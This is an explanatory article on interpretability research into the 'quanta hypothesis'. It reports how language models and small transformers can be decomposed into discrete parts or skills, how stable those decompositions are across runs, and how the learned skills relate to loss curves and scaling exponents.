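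The number of pieces the method used also hardly changed when the team made eight times as many available. Counted slightly differently, it stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. This is the strongest sign so far that a language model might have a definite number of parts.

However, decomposing the same model with different seeds produced different parts. The closest matches between runs had an average cosine similarity of only 0.28, compared with 1 for identical parts and 0.01 for parts before training. The patterns $u_c$ and $v_c$ matched better when compared separately, at about 0.5. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that many different decompositions may be equally valid. The quanta hypothesis assumes that the same quanta, not just the same number of them, recur in different networks, but here the parts differed even between decompositions of one network.

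The pieces also leave out much of what the model has learned. Keeping only the pieces with nonzero importance on each token raises the mean loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The decomposition therefore misses most of what late training adds. The missing part would show whether a network spends its later training learning rare new skills or refining common ones.

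With 205 pieces per token, practically every token would be polygenic. Many of these pieces are very general. For example, two that direct attention to recent tokens matter on more than 96% of all tokens. But even if only 20 of the 205 were particular to a token, its loss curve could look smooth. Importance is a matter of degree, and Bushnaq and colleagues suggest replacing their largely yes-or-no classification with a sliding cutoff. A single piece may also be only part of a skill, since a skill can need several pieces in different matrices. The team has a method for grouping pieces but didn't tune it carefully.

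### Rebuilding a network from quanta

Decomposing a finished model doesn't show when its parts appeared, so Minniti and colleagues searched for quanta during training. They trained a small transformer to turn numerals into English, so that 346 becomes "three hundred forty six", using 300 numbers of up to six digits. The task has few words and simple rules, so a skill such as adding "hundred" is easy to recognise.

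For each predicted word *e* and each stage *t* of training, they estimated how much the updates to one layer lowered the loss on that word. The estimate compares the word's gradient with the gradient for the whole training set, since an update helps a word if the two point in similar directions. They then approximated the results with a small number of candidate quanta:

$$P(e,t) \approx \sum_q a_q(e)\,\rho_q(t)$$

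Here $a_q(e)$ is 1 if the word needs quantum *q* and 0 if it doesn't, and $\rho_q(t)$ is the progress on that quantum at stage *t*. The team added candidates until the next one would have explained less than 3% of the variation in its layer, which left them with 13.

The progress curves were roughly step-like, although they were only required to be non-negative. Three quanta made nearly all their progress at the very start. The others did so in separate bands between about steps 250 and 1,500, out of 5,000. Rarer quanta tended to come later, as did those whose learning involved more of the network. This is some evidence for sudden learning, although a skill that improves exponentially also makes most of its progress early and then levels off.

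The yes-or-no values of $a_q(e)$ are an assumption. To measure its effect, Minniti's team compared the 13 quanta with the same number of components without the restrictions. On new words, the quanta explained 53%, 53% and 45% of the variation in the three layers, while the unrestricted components explained between 75% and 79%. Some of the gap must come from ruling out negative progress, because about a fifth of the estimated effects were harmful to the word. The rest presumably comes from treating each quantum as either on or off.

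The number of quanta again depended on the method. With a threshold of 1% instead of 3%, the same training run gave 22 candidates.

The team next built a network out of the 13 quanta, with about a third as many parameters as the transformer. Its predicted next word matched the transformer's 84.7% of the time, but errors accumulate over a whole number, and it got only 45.7% of complete number names right, compared with 70.3% for the transformer. Each quantum had three smaller working parts, which were easier to interpret than the quanta themselves, though the quanta were meant to be the skills. Of the 39 parts, 23 closely matched a simple description, such as being active just after the word "hundred", while only 6 of the 13 quanta did. Minniti and colleagues haven't yet checked whether the same quanta appear in other training runs, or applied the method to natural language, where they think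 complex skills may develop gradually.

In their theory, the time a network takes to learn a quantum depends on both how often the quantum is used and how complex it is, and that complexity depends on what the network has already learned. They tested this effect with pairs of parity tasks in which one task could build on the other. When both tasks were about equally common, the network learned the simpler one first in all 96 pairs. When the composite task was five times as common, the network learned it first in 73 of the 96, probably through a shortcut that didn't use the simpler task. The same tasks can therefore break down into different quanta, depending on the training data.

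In larger hierarchies of parity tasks with chosen frequencies, the scaling exponents for parameters were 0.20, 0.26 and 0.32, close to the predicted 0.20, 0.25 and 0.34. The exponents for data were 10% to 27% above the predictions and depended on the range of the fit. In one case with a predicted exponent of 0.25, fitting the earlier half of the range gave 0.43 and fitting the later half gave 0.12.

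Minniti's team also worked in the opposite direction, starting from a program that names numbers in 20 explicit steps. They trained a network with one quantum for each step, then trained an ordinary transformer to reproduce that network's internal signals as well as the right answers. The share of number names the transformer got completely right rose from 84.9% to 94.7%, and from 61.7% to 89.0% on numbers with zeros in the middle, such as 3002. A transformer can thus benefit from a division into discrete skills. But when the same transformer learned from the answers alone, its layers matched the program's steps much less closely, so it had not learned this particular division by itself.
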